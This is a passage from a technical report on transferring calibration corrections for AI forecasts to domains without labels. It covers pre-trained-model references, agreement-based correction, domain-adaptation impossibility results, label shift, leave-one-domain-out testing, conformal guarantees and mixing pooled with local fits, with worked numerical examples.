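On BIG-bench, a far more varied collection of tasks, the pooled temperature closed 58% of the gap for FLAN-T5-XL and Thermometer closed 88%, but for LLaMA-2-Chat Thermometer was not clearly better than the pooled temperature.

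Thermometer needs few questions from the new task but many labelled tasks for training. A temperature based on a single question worked nearly as well as one based on 128, probably because the questions within a task are so alike. The calibration error fell sharply when the number of training tasks rose from five to ten, and kept falling slowly up to 56. ForecastBench has only nine question sources, so a network trained on them would have little to learn from. Thermometer also predicts a slope but no intercept, and requires access to the model's internal representations.

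### Using the pre-trained model as a reference

Developers pre-train a language model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give useful answers. Post-training often makes the model overconfident. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the pre-trained version to correct this overconfidence. Its method, DACA, needs no labelled domain.

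1. Give the same unlabelled multiple-choice questions to both versions and record the probability each assigns to every option.
2. Keep only the questions on which both versions prefer the same answer.
3. Choose the temperature τ that brings the post-trained probabilities as close as possible to the pre-trained ones, by minimising the average of ∑ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ(τ)). Here pᵢ is the pre-trained probability of option i, and qᵢ(τ) is the post-trained probability after scaling.

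Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and the pre-trained version gives A a probability of 70% while the post-trained version gives it 95%. A temperature of about 3.5 turns 95% into 70%. Now suppose the pre-trained version gives A only 30%. No positive temperature can lower the post-trained version's 95% below 50%, so the best fit to this question is an infinite temperature, which makes every forecast 50%. A few such questions can make the whole correction too strong. The 30% is also the probability of the answer that the pre-trained version ranked second, and that answer may well be correct.

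On the MMLU subjects, DACA lowered Gemma-3-12B's Brier score from 0.235 to 0.154, while a temperature fitted to labels lowered it to 0.159. The two methods' scores were within 0.006 for all four models in the main test. But the labels came from MMLU's small validation sets, so the result does not show that DACA can match a temperature fitted to plenty of local data.

The reference can even be a different model. With the pre-trained Gemma-3-12B as a reference, DACA reduced GPT-4o's calibration error on medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0%. With either of two other pre-trained models, which were less well calibrated on those questions, the error fell to about 8%. The result therefore depends on how well calibrated the reference is, and checking that in a new domain requires labels.

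Later methods refine the idea. *DiCal* (2026) reports a calibration error of 2.9% for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, compared with 7.8% for DACA and 10.8% for the raw model. The improvement was smaller for a 32-billion-parameter model, where the error was 11.3% for the raw model, 11.0% with DACA and 9.2% with DiCal. *SupportCal* (2026) brings back some of the questions on which the versions disagree, weighting them partly by how much support the pre-trained version gives the chosen answer. Adding a moderate amount of disagreement improved calibration, but the benefit shrank as the full set came back at full weight. *BaseCal* (2026) extends the approach to free-form answers by using the pre-trained version to assess the post-trained version's text.

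The approach may not suit models that reason at length before answering. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found that confidence taken from the pre-trained model was poorly calibrated for the nine reasoning models they studied.

### Using agreement in place of correctness

Zollo and colleagues replaced the missing labels with agreement between samples. The model answers each unlabelled question twice, and the analyst records 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. One such result reveals little about a single question, so the analyst pools hundreds of questions to estimate how often answers with a given confidence are repeated. Isotonic regression then replaces the raw confidence with that repetition rate. After the fit, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

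Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, the raw confidence, based on the probabilities of the words in the response, had an average Brier score of 0.222. The agreement-based correction lowered it to 0.167. A version that also learned a new confidence score from the model's internal state reached 0.162, and the same procedure trained on correct answers instead of agreement reached 0.147. The version with the learned score therefore closed 80% of the gap between raw confidence and training on correct answers, without using labels.

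Agreement was a better substitute for correctness in mathematics than in factual question answering. The learned version had a calibration error of 0.046 in mathematics, close to the 0.038 achieved with labels, but 0.119 on factual questions, compared with 0.064 with labels. The correction treats repeated errors as right answers. Such errors are probably less common in mathematics because wrong sums scatter over many values, while a model that has learned a false fact tends to repeat it.

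Zollo and colleagues also fitted the correction on one dataset and applied it to another. Between two sets of mathematics problems, the simple version raised the Brier score from 0.127 to 0.153, so a shared subject did not ensure that the correction would transfer. The version with the learned score left the Brier score almost unchanged there, at 0.126, and lowered the average for transfers between factual datasets from 0.315 to 0.244. An analyst with unlabelled questions from the new domain can avoid transferring a correction from another dataset by measuring agreement in the new domain.

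Forecasts of future events are harder to handle this way because they can partly agree, as 60% and 70% do, whereas two answers to a sum either match or don't. Counting both forecasts as "yes" would measure how often the model's forecasts fall on the same side of 50%, so a model that forecasts 60% every time would get a repetition rate of 100%. An analyst would instead have to use a correction estimated from questions that have already resolved, and no published study appears to have tested a way to choose the most similar ones.

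## What unlabelled data cannot determine

Finally, a transfer assumes that a forecast with a given spread means the same in the new domain as in the domain where the analyst fitted the correction. No amount of unlabelled data can confirm this.

### One set of forecasts, two possible truths

Suppose an AI system forecasts 80% for every question in two unlabelled domains, with the same spread each time. The events happen 80% of the time in domain A and 50% of the time in domain B. A method that uses no outcomes receives the same data from both domains, so it must return the same probability q for both. Compared with forecasting the true rate, forecasting q raises the average Brier score by (q − 0.8)² in A and (q − 0.5)² in B.

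| Forecast after correction, q | Excess in A | Excess in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (no correction) | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.65 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 |

The best worst-case choice is 0.65, which is wrong in both domains. More unlabelled questions wouldn't help, because they would all have the same forecast.

A and B can also be two possible sets of outcomes for the same questions, so the argument holds even though real domains always differ at least in the wording of their questions. The analyst must then choose a correction without knowing which set is real. The wording may help the analyst choose, but only if the analyst already knows from labelled questions elsewhere how wording relates to outcomes. Differences like the one between A and B do occur, for example between the political and weather markets in Le's data.

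### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general version of this argument for methods that predict yes or no. The method receives labelled examples from one domain and unlabelled examples from another, and it must predict the labels in the second. They considered three assumptions:

- The chance of a "yes" given the input is the same in both domains, which is called covariate shift.
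- The unlabelled inputs of the two domains have similar distributions.
- Some single predictor from a simple family is accurate in both domains.

Three assumptions are often used to justify transferring a predictor to a domain without labelled outcomes: covariate shift, meaning that inputs relate to outcomes in the same way in both domains; similar input distributions in the two domains; and the existence of a single predictor with low error in both. The second and third together guarantee success, even without covariate shift. Covariate shift combined with only one of them does not, however much data the method receives.

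The proof resembles the example of A and B. The possible inputs are numbered, and the labelled domain contains only odd numbers while the unlabelled domain contains only even ones. The two sets interleave so finely that their distributions look almost the same. Two rules agree on every odd number, but one labels all even numbers "yes" and the other labels them all "no". Covariate shift holds under both rules, because no input occurs in both domains. A method that is right on 70% of the even numbers under one rule is right on only 30% under the other, so any method is wrong on at least half of them under one of the rules.

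Hardly any question appears in two sets of AI questions, just as no number is both odd and even. If "input" means the full text of a question, assuming covariate shift therefore constrains almost nothing. The assumption becomes substantive when the input is a summary that recurs across domains, such as the forecast and its spread. The theorem's key assumption is that a single predictor is accurate in both domains. For calibration, this corresponds to a single correction that suits both, which an analyst can check only with outcomes from the new domain.

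Ben-David and colleagues also examined a popular remedy, giving more weight to the labelled examples that most resemble the unlabelled ones. In one of their examples, this reduces the error from 100% to nearly zero. In another, the method receives the same data but the hidden labels are reversed, and it raises the error from zero to nearly 100%.

Later work has only partly closed the gap. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, although most of those examples can be unlabelled. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which features look the same in both domains and predict well in the labelled one, but predict poorly in the unlabelled one.

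Other researchers let the algorithm withhold predictions. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), it may reject the whole task if it detects a change in the inputs. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024), it may abstain on inputs for which the training data provide too little information. Withholding predictions is sensible for questions unlike any in the labelled domains, but it would not help with A and B. Their unlabelled data are identical, so the algorithm would have to accept both or reject both.

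### Estimating accuracy without labels

Even estimating only the forecasts' accuracy in the new domain requires assumptions beyond the data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, even with perfect knowledge of the labelled domain and of the new domain's inputs, an arbitrary predictor's accuracy can be determined only if further assumptions fix the chance of each outcome given the input. No single method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of change between domains.

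They illustrate this with two common assumptions, covariate shift and label shift. Under label shift, only the base rate changes, so the mix of forecasts stays the same among events that happen and among those that don't.

Suppose that half the events in a labelled domain happen, and that the system is perfectly calibrated there, forecasting 90% for half of the questions and 10% for the rest. In a new domain, it forecasts 90% for 74% of the questions. Both assumptions fit these data, but they imply different corrections.

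| In the new domain | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 69% | 80% |
| Right value for a forecast of 90% | 90% | 97% |
| Right value for a forecast of 10% | 10% | 31% |

The impossibility results describe the worst case, and label-free estimates can still work well on the changes that occur in practice. Garg and colleagues' own method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled cases above it equals the system's accuracy on all the labelled cases. It then uses the share of unlabelled cases above that threshold as its estimate of accuracy in the new domain. On a range of benchmarks, mostly of images, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues point out that it must still fail for some changes.

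Knowing where a system does better or worse may also be enough. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) had LLMs predict a classifier's mistakes in 15 domains and used those predictions to rank the domains. The rankings were more reliable when accuracy differed a lot between domains and when the predicted mistakes matched the real ones. The second condition can't be checked without labels. Correcting the forecasts also requires the actual frequencies, not just their order.

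Calibration may be harder to estimate than accuracy. *The Verification Tax* (2026) tested three models on 14,042 MMLU questions. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy in all three, but in two of them confidence was not significantly related to the size of the calibration gap. The paper also proves that, for a broad class of miscalibrated systems, any label-free estimate of calibration error has a worst-case expected error of at least 0.5. Always guessing 0.5 does as well, because calibration error lies between 0 and 1.

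The paper applies this limit to an AI judge J "regardless of J's capability". This is too pessimistic in practice, because a judge that can work out the right answer is in effect supplying labels. However, the analyst doesn't know how often the judge is right.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) has a numerical example of this difficulty. Suppose a system gives a set of answers 90% confidence, and a judge calls 62% of them correct. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time, 70% of the answers are actually correct, but if it is wrong 10% of the time, 65% are. The example is built so that both explanations fit the judge's verdicts equally well at every confidence level.

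A second judge could help if its errors were independent of the first's, because their disagreements would then indicate how often they are wrong. Two judges that are each wrong 20% of the time would disagree on 32% of the answers, and two that are wrong 10% of the time would disagree on 18%. But Kohli found that models from different families make the same mistakes, and shared mistakes make judges look more reliable than they are.

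### When a forecast keeps its meaning

If covariate shift holds for the forecast and its spread, the fitted correction can be used unchanged. Difficult questions may be much more common in the new domain, and the system may be right less often. But if it gives those questions suitably lower confidence, events given a corrected forecast of 60% will still happen 60% of the time.

This is most plausible when one model answers similar questions in one format and the same rules decide what counts as correct. It fails if the model saw the answers to the labelled questions in training, because a confidence of 90% may then reflect memory in the labelled domain and guesswork in the unlabelled one. A change in grading has a similar effect. Fedorova and colleagues counted an MMLU answer as correct if the model chose the right option, but required a PopQA answer to match a listed answer or alias exactly,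 apart from minor formatting. A correct PopQA answer in unusual words would count as an error, even if the model's confidence was justified.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most methods for estimating performance without labels rest on strong assumptions about the source of the distribution shift. In practice, the cases and the quality of the data can change at the same time.

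### When only the base rate changes

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) describes a case in which label shift is plausible. A bank uses a model to sort customer messages, one in ten of which is a complaint. After a service outage, four in ten are complaints. If the complaints read much as they did before, only the base rate has changed.

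The correction then follows from Bayes' rule. It adds the same amount to every forecast's log-odds:

shift = (log-odds of the new base rate) − (log-odds of the old base rate).

Qwen3-8B answered 83.3% of the MMLU questions and 21.1% of the PopQA questions correctly. The log-odds of these figures are 1.61 and −1.32, a shift of −2.93. A calibrated confidence of 0.90 on MMLU has log-odds of 2.20, which the shift lowers to −0.73 on PopQA, a probability of about 0.33. A confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.84, and one of 0.50 becomes 0.05.

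Label shift changes the intercept in Platt scaling but not the slope. This supports transferring the slope to a new domain while being cautious about reusing the intercept.

However, label shift does not hold even between MMLU and the similar MMLU-Pro. If it did, the average squared error for right answers would be the same on both, as would the average for wrong answers. Because these averages lie between 0 and 1, the Brier score could not change by more than the accuracy. But from MMLU to MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell by 0.079 while the Brier score of the raw confidence rose by 0.126. MMLU and PopQA pass this check, but that doesn't prove label shift holds between them.

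Even the exact base rate may not be enough. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) studied a model that predicts from the first steps of an AI coding agent's work whether the agent will succeed. Cao left out each of ten agents in turn, trained the model on the other nine, and corrected its predictions for the omitted agent using that agent's true success rate. The correction reduced the average calibration gap from 10.6 to 4.2 percentage points for confident predictions of failure, but only from 1.9 to 1.7 for confident predictions of success. For GPT-5-mini, the model gave an average success probability of 97% in cases where the agent succeeded 78% of the time, and a gap of 14 points remained after the correction. The study tested transfer to new agents rather than new subjects, and all ten agents had worked on the same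 500 tasks.

### Estimating the base rate from forecasts

Under label shift, the new base rate can be estimated from the unlabelled forecasts, usually by expectation-maximisation (EM), which is unrelated to EMOS.

1. Start with the base rate of the labelled domain.
2. Correct every forecast in the new domain to the current base rate, using the formula above.
3. Take the average of the corrected forecasts as the new base rate.
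4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the base rate stops changing.

In the example with 74% of forecasts at 90%, the estimated base rate rises from 50% to 69%, 76%, 78% and 79%, then settles at 80%, which is correct under label shift. Under covariate shift, the true base rate is 69%, and the method makes calibrated forecasts worse.

The method also needs forecasts that were calibrated in the labelled domain. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) gives an example where the error grows with both the miscalibration and the size of the shift. In this report's example, an overconfident system that forecasts 99% and 1% instead of 90% and 10% would give a base rate estimate of 74% or 75% instead of 80%. An underconfident system that forecasts 80% and 20% would give 90%. In domains A and B, where every forecast is the same, the forecasts contain no information about the base rate, so the method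 returns its starting value.

When label shift holds, the corrections can work well. In a simulated example in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), recalibrating with estimated base rates gave almost identical results to recalibrating with the true ones. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) derives an estimate of the calibration error.

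The gains for an actual AI system were smaller. A model that was never trained on a task has no known starting base rate, so Iqbal and colleagues used its average prediction on a separate set of unlabelled examples. They tested this on the commercial model Jev, resampling five datasets to simulate label shift. EM lowered the calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech. The hate speech error was already about 28 points before any shift, so most of it remained. The changes on the other three datasets were not statistically significant, and recalibration with labels worked far better. The resampling also guaranteed label shift, which cannot be assumed in real domains.

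### When domains are draws from one population

An analyst can also assume that the domains are exchangeable, meaning that the new one can be treated as another random draw from the population that supplied the labelled ones. Its correction may differ from theirs, but it should fall around the same average, with about the same spread.

Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, apply this idea to measurements that stand in for an outcome nobody has observed yet. They treat the bias in each domain as a draw from a normal distribution and estimate that distribution's mean ρ and variance γ² from past domains. In a new domain, they subtract ρ from the estimate and add γ² to its variance. The resulting guarantee holds on average over domains, not for each one.

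If the unlabelled domain were exchangeable with the labelled ones, and nine out of ten of those had behaved like A and one like B, the best forecast would be 0.77. Its average excess Brier score would be 0.0081, compared with 0.0090 for leaving the forecast at 0.80. In a domain like B, the 0.77 forecast would still have an excess of 0.073.

A pooled temperature worked well across the 57 MMLU subjects, but they are a favourable case because they belong to one benchmark and share a format. The assumption is much weaker when a domain lacks labels because its questions differ from labelled ones. Forecasting questions that have already resolved tend to concern events that happen soon and are easy to verify. Questions about when AI will match human workers remain open partly because that may not happen soon and is hard to verify. Likewise, unanswered Stack Exchange questions are probably harder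 than answered ones.

### Why weather stations are an easier case

The theorems are not specific to AI, so they also apply to weather stations. An unobserved valley could in principle be ten degrees colder than every forecast for it, but weather forecasters have better reasons to rule out such errors than people calibrating AI forecasts do.

| | Weather stations | AI task domains |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the forecasts | One physical model run for the whole region | Often one AI model, but with different prompts, tools and grading rules |
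| Distance between sites | Map position and altitude | No established measure |
| Timing | The same days everywhere | Usually no common dates |
| Labelled sites or domains | 69 to 506 in the main transfer tests | Four benchmarks or nine question sources in typical tests |
| Why outcomes are missing | Nobody installed an instrument | The answer is often late, costly or disputed |

Forecasts from a single physical model are more likely to mean the same thing in different places, because the same equations produce them everywhere. Geography is continuous, which limits how much the right correction can change over a short distance. Stations in the same region get related weather on the same dates, so a forecaster can check whether the model was too warm last week at the stations around an unobserved site. With many stations, the forecaster can also measure how much corrections vary from station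 to station, which is hard to do with four benchmarks.

Some of this advantage comes from the design of the tests. Lakatos began with 419 German temperature stations and kept the 99 that had observations for every day of the study. Her held-out stations came from those 99, so they resembled the training stations much more than a randomly chosen mountain site would.

### How far stable habits help

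Transferring the calibration of weather forecasts also fails at unusual sites, as it did around Frankfurt and on the Feldberg.

Unlike geographic locations, AI domains also have a model in common, and its habits may be stable across them. Fedorova and colleagues show six MMLU topics, from nutrition to computer security, where Qwen3-8B's initial confidence was above 90%. In all six, a single correction for the whole benchmark left confidence too high when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it didn't. Zollo and colleagues fitted their agreement-based correction to questions in one group of languages and tested it on other languages. It lowered the average calibration error from 0.14 to 0.08, although their formal guarantee no longer applies when the languages change.

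These habits are specific to each model, so success with one model is weak evidence of success with another. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) compares a new label-free method with DACA, which uses the pre-trained version of a model as its reference. The table gives calibration errors on MMLU.

| Model | Raw | DACA | New label-free method | Temperature fitted to labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
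| Qwen3-8B | 0.175 | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.286 | 0.034 | 0.142 | 0.037 |

For each model, one of the label-free methods did about as well as calibration with labels, but it was a different method for each model, so an analyst without labels would not have known which to choose.

Even stable habits do not determine the base rate, and knowing the base rate can improve forecasts more than a transferred correction does. Someone who knew only Qwen3-8B's accuracy on PopQA could have given every answer a 21% chance of being right, which would have produced a Brier score of 0.166. That is better than all but one of the twelve corrections that Fedorova and colleagues transferred to PopQA from other benchmarks.

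## Testing a transferred correction and adding a few labels

Before correcting forecasts in an unlabelled domain, an analyst can test the transfer on domains with known outcomes, much as Lakatos did with 30 held-out weather stations. The test shows how often such corrections work in a new domain, but the unlabelled domain may still be an exception. Even a few dozen labels from that domain reduce this risk considerably.

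### Leaving out one domain at a time

Suppose an analyst has ten labelled domains, with forecasts from the same model, prompt and tools. A leave-one-domain-out test then has five steps.

1. Set one domain aside with all its outcomes. If a question appears in several domains or on several dates, keep all its copies on the same side of the split.
2. Fit three corrections to the other nine domains: a pooled one on all of them, a nearest-domain one on the most similar, and a semi-local one on a group of similar domains. Make every choice here, including how to measure similarity, without looking at the outcomes set aside.
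3. Apply each correction to the forecasts in the omitted domain and compute its Brier score.
4. Score the raw forecasts and a local fit on the same questions. For the local fit, use each half of the domain's questions to correct the other half.
5. Repeat for every domain. Report the mean, the worst domain and the number of domains that got worse.

The share of the gap closed is useful here, but it becomes meaningless when the local fit barely improves on the raw forecasts, because its denominator is then almost zero. A study should therefore also report the differences in Brier score.

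A correction can improve the mean score across domains while doing serious harm in one of them. If it lowers the Brier score by 0.03 in eight domains and raises it by 0.10 in a ninth, the mean still improves by 0.016. Getting similar parameters from each fit doesn't rule out such a failure. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) ran a leave-one-domain-out test of a method that uses a single temperature to place written survey answers on a rating scale. Seven of the eight fits gave the same temperature, yet the method gave exactly the right rating for 7 of 8 answers about agreement and only 3 of 9 about importance.

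The worst domain's result is also partly due to chance. Suppose a correction moves every forecast from 70% to 80% when the true probability is 75%, so it doesn't change the Brier score on average. In a domain with 24 questions, the measured change in Brier score has a standard error of 0.018. In the worst of eight such domains, the score would typically worsen by about 0.025 by chance alone.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) stresses that what the analyst leaves out must match the intended use. The analyst needs to leave out whole sources if the correction is for forecasts on a new question source, and whole models if it is for a new AI model.

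### Why random splits mislead

A random split puts questions from every domain on both sides, so it tests the correction on the same mix of domains used to fit it. In the earlier example, every forecast in domains A and B is 80%, but the events happen 80% of the time in A and 50% in B. With equal numbers of questions from each, a pooled correction fitted to a random half changes every forecast to 65%. In the other half, 65% of the events happen, so the correction looks perfectly calibrated.

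Its excess Brier score is 0.0225 in each domain. Leaving out one whole domain at a time raises the excess to 0.09 in each, because a correction fitted to A forecasts 80% in B and one fitted to B forecasts 50% in A.

In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) compared the two kinds of split on Laya, an open model that chooses among given options and returns a probability for each. They fitted a separate temperature for each of four groups of questions, defined by question type and number of options. With random splits, the average calibration error over the four groups fell from 0.143 to 0.073. When they held out each of seven question sets in turn, it fell only to 0.099. Across 33 versions of the model, the correction helped 31 with random splits but only 21 with whole sets held out.

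All 25 yes-or-no questions came from one set, so holding out that set left no similar questions for fitting the correction. If their probabilities stayed uncorrected, this accounts for about four fifths of the main model's loss, the difference between 0.073 and 0.099. A random split would rarely reveal this problem because it nearly always leaves some questions of each kind in the training data.

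### Seven other domains or sixteen labels

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* provides the most direct comparison of transferred corrections with a small local fit. Eight small AI judges, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, estimated the probability that answers in eight domains, including mathematics, code, summaries and trivia, were correct. Each domain had 40 answers, 24 of them for testing. The table gives average Brier scores, calculated from the reported changes, over 448 combinations of judge, source domain and target domain.

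| Correction | Labels used | Brier score | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.414 | – |
| Platt scaling | One other domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | One other domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the target domain | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the target domain | 0.243 | 9% |

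The pooled temperature closed most of the gap between the raw scores and the 16-label fit. But a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, so the pooled correction did no better than ignoring the judges. Most of its large gain probably came from moving very overconfident forecasts toward 50%.

Platt scaling transferred worse because it also carries over an intercept. In a fifth of the single-domain fits, the slope was practically zero. The correction then gave every answer the same probability, close to the share of correct answers in the source domain, which was often wrong for the target domain.

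The transferred correction did more harm to the stronger judge. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started from a raw score of 0.299, where lower is better. Platt scaling from one other domain raised their score by 0.018 on average and made 55% of the cases worse, while 16 target labels lowered it by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. The transferred correction raised its score by 0.052, and the 16 labels lowered it by the same amount. Only one frontier model was tested and the tests were short, but the results suggest that a correction developed on weak models may be harmful on strong ones.

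Differences in accuracy between domains poorly predicted which transfers would fail. Their correlation with the change in Brier score was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. Measuring the difference also requires labels from the target domain, which are more useful for fitting a correction there. The study derived a statistical test that rejects a transferred correction only when its calibration error must exceed a set limit. Even with 1,024 target labels, the test rejected only 13% of the bad corrections.

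### The number of domains is the sample size

The 448 combinations reuse the same eight judges and eight domains, so they provide less evidence than 448 independent tests would. When the study allowed for this, the interval for the average effect of transferred Platt scaling ran from an improvement of 0.149 to a deterioration of 0.005.

For a claim about new domains, extra questions in old ones soon stop helping. If K domains have n questions each, the standard error of the average gain is

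√((γ² + v/n)/K),

where γ is the standard deviation of the true gain from domain to domain and v is the variance of the gain from question to question. More questions shrink only v/n. Suppose γ is 0.03 and v is 0.0075, as in the example of forecasts moved from 70% to 80%. Four domains with 1,000 questions each give a standard error of 0.015. Sixteen domains with 50 questions each give 0.008, with a fifth as many questions.

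Variety among domains also affects performance. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) reports that the expected error on new groups rose as the groups differed more from one another.

### A guarantee for the next domain

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a limit on the next one without assuming that errors follow any particular distribution. The simplest version for domains needs one score from each, such as the change in Brier score that a correction causes. An analyst fits the correction on some domains and scores it on K others. If the new domain is exchangeable with those K, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1. It is the worst of them all with probability 1/(K + 1), if there are no ties. The worst of the K observed scores is therefore a limit that holds for the next domain with probability

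K/(K + 1).

A 90% guarantee requires K to be at least 9, and a 95% guarantee requires at least 19. With four benchmarks, the guarantee can be no higher than 80%. If the correction raised the Brier score by 0.02 in the worst of nine domains, there is at least a 90% chance that it will raise the score by no more than 0.02 in the tenth, measured on a similar number of questions.

The domains used for fitting don't count towards K. ForecastBench has nine question sources, so an analyst who fits on four and scores on five gets a guarantee of at most 83%. Leave-one-domain-out scores use more of the data, but each comes from a slightly different correction, so the ranking argument no longer applies exactly. For numerical predictions, *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) solves this by building the interval around the whole range of the leave-one-out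 predictions. The guarantee then holds, but the intervals may be wide.

Other methods cover individual cases in a new group, which suits numerical grades. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, draw one observation from each group, which makes the observations exchangeable. If the interval's two ends are ranked observations, a 90% interval needs 19 groups, because each end may miss only 5% of cases. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use every observation. Their method gives each of the K groups a weight of 1/(K + 1), shared equally among its cases, and assigns the last 1/(K + 1) to an infinite error that stands for the unseen group. With fewer than nine groups, the 90% limit on the error is infinite, so the interval includes every possible value.

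Having few groups also makes the intervals wider than necessary. In one simulation by Lee and colleagues, intervals meant to cover 80% of cases covered 85.5% when the limit was set from ten groups. With 50 larger groups, they covered 81.3% and were 29% narrower.

The guarantee is an average over domains, so intervals that cover every case in nine domains out of ten and none in the tenth still have 90% coverage. Duchi and colleagues offer a stronger version in which, with 90% probability, the intervals cover at least 90% of the cases in a new domain. They also show that no method can guarantee coverage in each domain without further assumptions.

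A limit learned in one domain has no such protection. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) estimated the ratings of AI models from judges' verdicts and attached intervals with a nominal coverage of 90%. When the intervals were carried over from one collection of comparisons to two others, their coverage was 71% and 82%. Refitting their width with human-based ratings from each new collection raised coverage to about 94% in both. The formula that produced the ratings, which are the centres of the intervals, transferred almost without loss, whereas at the German weather stations the width transferred better than the centre.

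### What a few labels buy

The base rate is the first thing to estimate from a small random sample of labelled questions. The estimate's standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the base rate and n is the number of labels. For a base rate near 50%, this is 9 percentage points with 30 labels and 5 with 100.

That precision is already useful. If an analyst gives every question the estimated base rate, the estimation error raises the Brier score by p(1 − p)/n on average. For Qwen3-8B on PopQA, the exact rate gives a Brier score of 0.166. A rate estimated from 30 labels would give about 0.172, which is still better than ten of the twelve corrections transferred from other benchmarks.

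Adjusting the slope takes few labels as well. In Khan and Misri's experiment, ten labels for each kind of question reduced temperature scaling's average calibration error to 0.089, and 320 labels reduced it only to 0.078. Platt scaling did better from 40 labels onward and reached 0.046 with 320. But the labels must represent each kind of question. Using a single temperature for all kinds raised the overall calibration error from 0.073 to 0.173, because the model was overconfident on questions with twelve options and underconfident on those with three to five.

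*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) compared a transferred temperature with one fitted to 100 labels from the target dataset. The comparison covered three models that classify prompts and responses as safe or harmful. The table gives the models' average calibration errors.

| Task | Raw | Transferred temperature | 100 target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
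| Prompts | 25.3% | 24.1% | 18.7% |
| Responses | 12.7% | 13.5% | 10.0% |

The transferred temperature barely helped with prompts and did slight harm with responses. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), a temperature transferred to a different kind of question raised one LLaMA model's calibration error from 0.178 to 0.251.

Retraining a model takes far more labels. Fadli and colleagues found that classifiers trained on a regional language needed more than 500 labels to match the commercial model Jev in nine of ten languages.

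*BUDDY* combines a large dataset with a small one from the target domain. It first learns an ensemble of corrections on the large dataset, then fits separate temperatures for groups of cases, and finally adapts the result by giving more weight to examples that resemble the target. It reports consistent improvements over other methods on multiple-choice and open-ended questions, but it assumes that both datasets involve the same task and partly overlap.

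Weighting source questions by their resemblance to the target questions can't help when the two sets don't overlap. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a classifier could typically tell source questions from target questions perfectly, so no source question resembled the target more than the others did. The weights were therefore almost equal, and weighted Platt scaling scored 0.362, the same as ordinary Platt scaling.

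Unlabelled examples can help when the new domain is a new mix of familiar subjects. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) trained a model to predict a correction from a few unlabelled questions. On mixes of MMLU subjects, the predicted correction gave PaLM2-Large a 16% lower calibration error than a single pooled correction did.

### Mixing pooled and local parameters

With a few labels, the analyst need not choose between the pooled correction and a noisy local one. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* mixes the two according to the number n of resolved questions in the domain:

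parameter = (1 − w) × pooled + w × local, with w = n/(n + 50).

| Labels in the domain | Weight on the local parameters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.80 |

If the pooled slope is 1.4 and the local estimate is 0.6, the rule gives a slope of 1.27 with ten labels and 1.0 with 50. With no labels, it returns the pooled correction, so its starting point is the transferred correction. Murphy's penalty on source offsets has a similar effect.

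The study applied this rule to combination weights rather than Platt parameters. The weights combine the forecasts of four LLMs with an external forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. Using the same weights for all sources gave a Brier score of 0.0743, and mixing in source-specific weights lowered it to 0.0732. The method also leaves the external forecast unchanged until 150 questions have resolved across all sources, a sensible precaution for a pooled correction too.

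The constant of 50 was chosen in advance and may not suit other parameters. In theory, it should equal the noise variance of a single label divided by the variance of the true parameter between domains. For a base rate near 50%, a constant of 50 is right if the standard deviation of base rates between domains is only 7 points. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the constant should be 3, and ten labels should get a weight of 0.77. Base rates on ForecastBench range from nearly 0% to 99%, so a few local labels should move the intercept substantially. The slope probably varies less and is harder to estimate, which justifies a larger constant.

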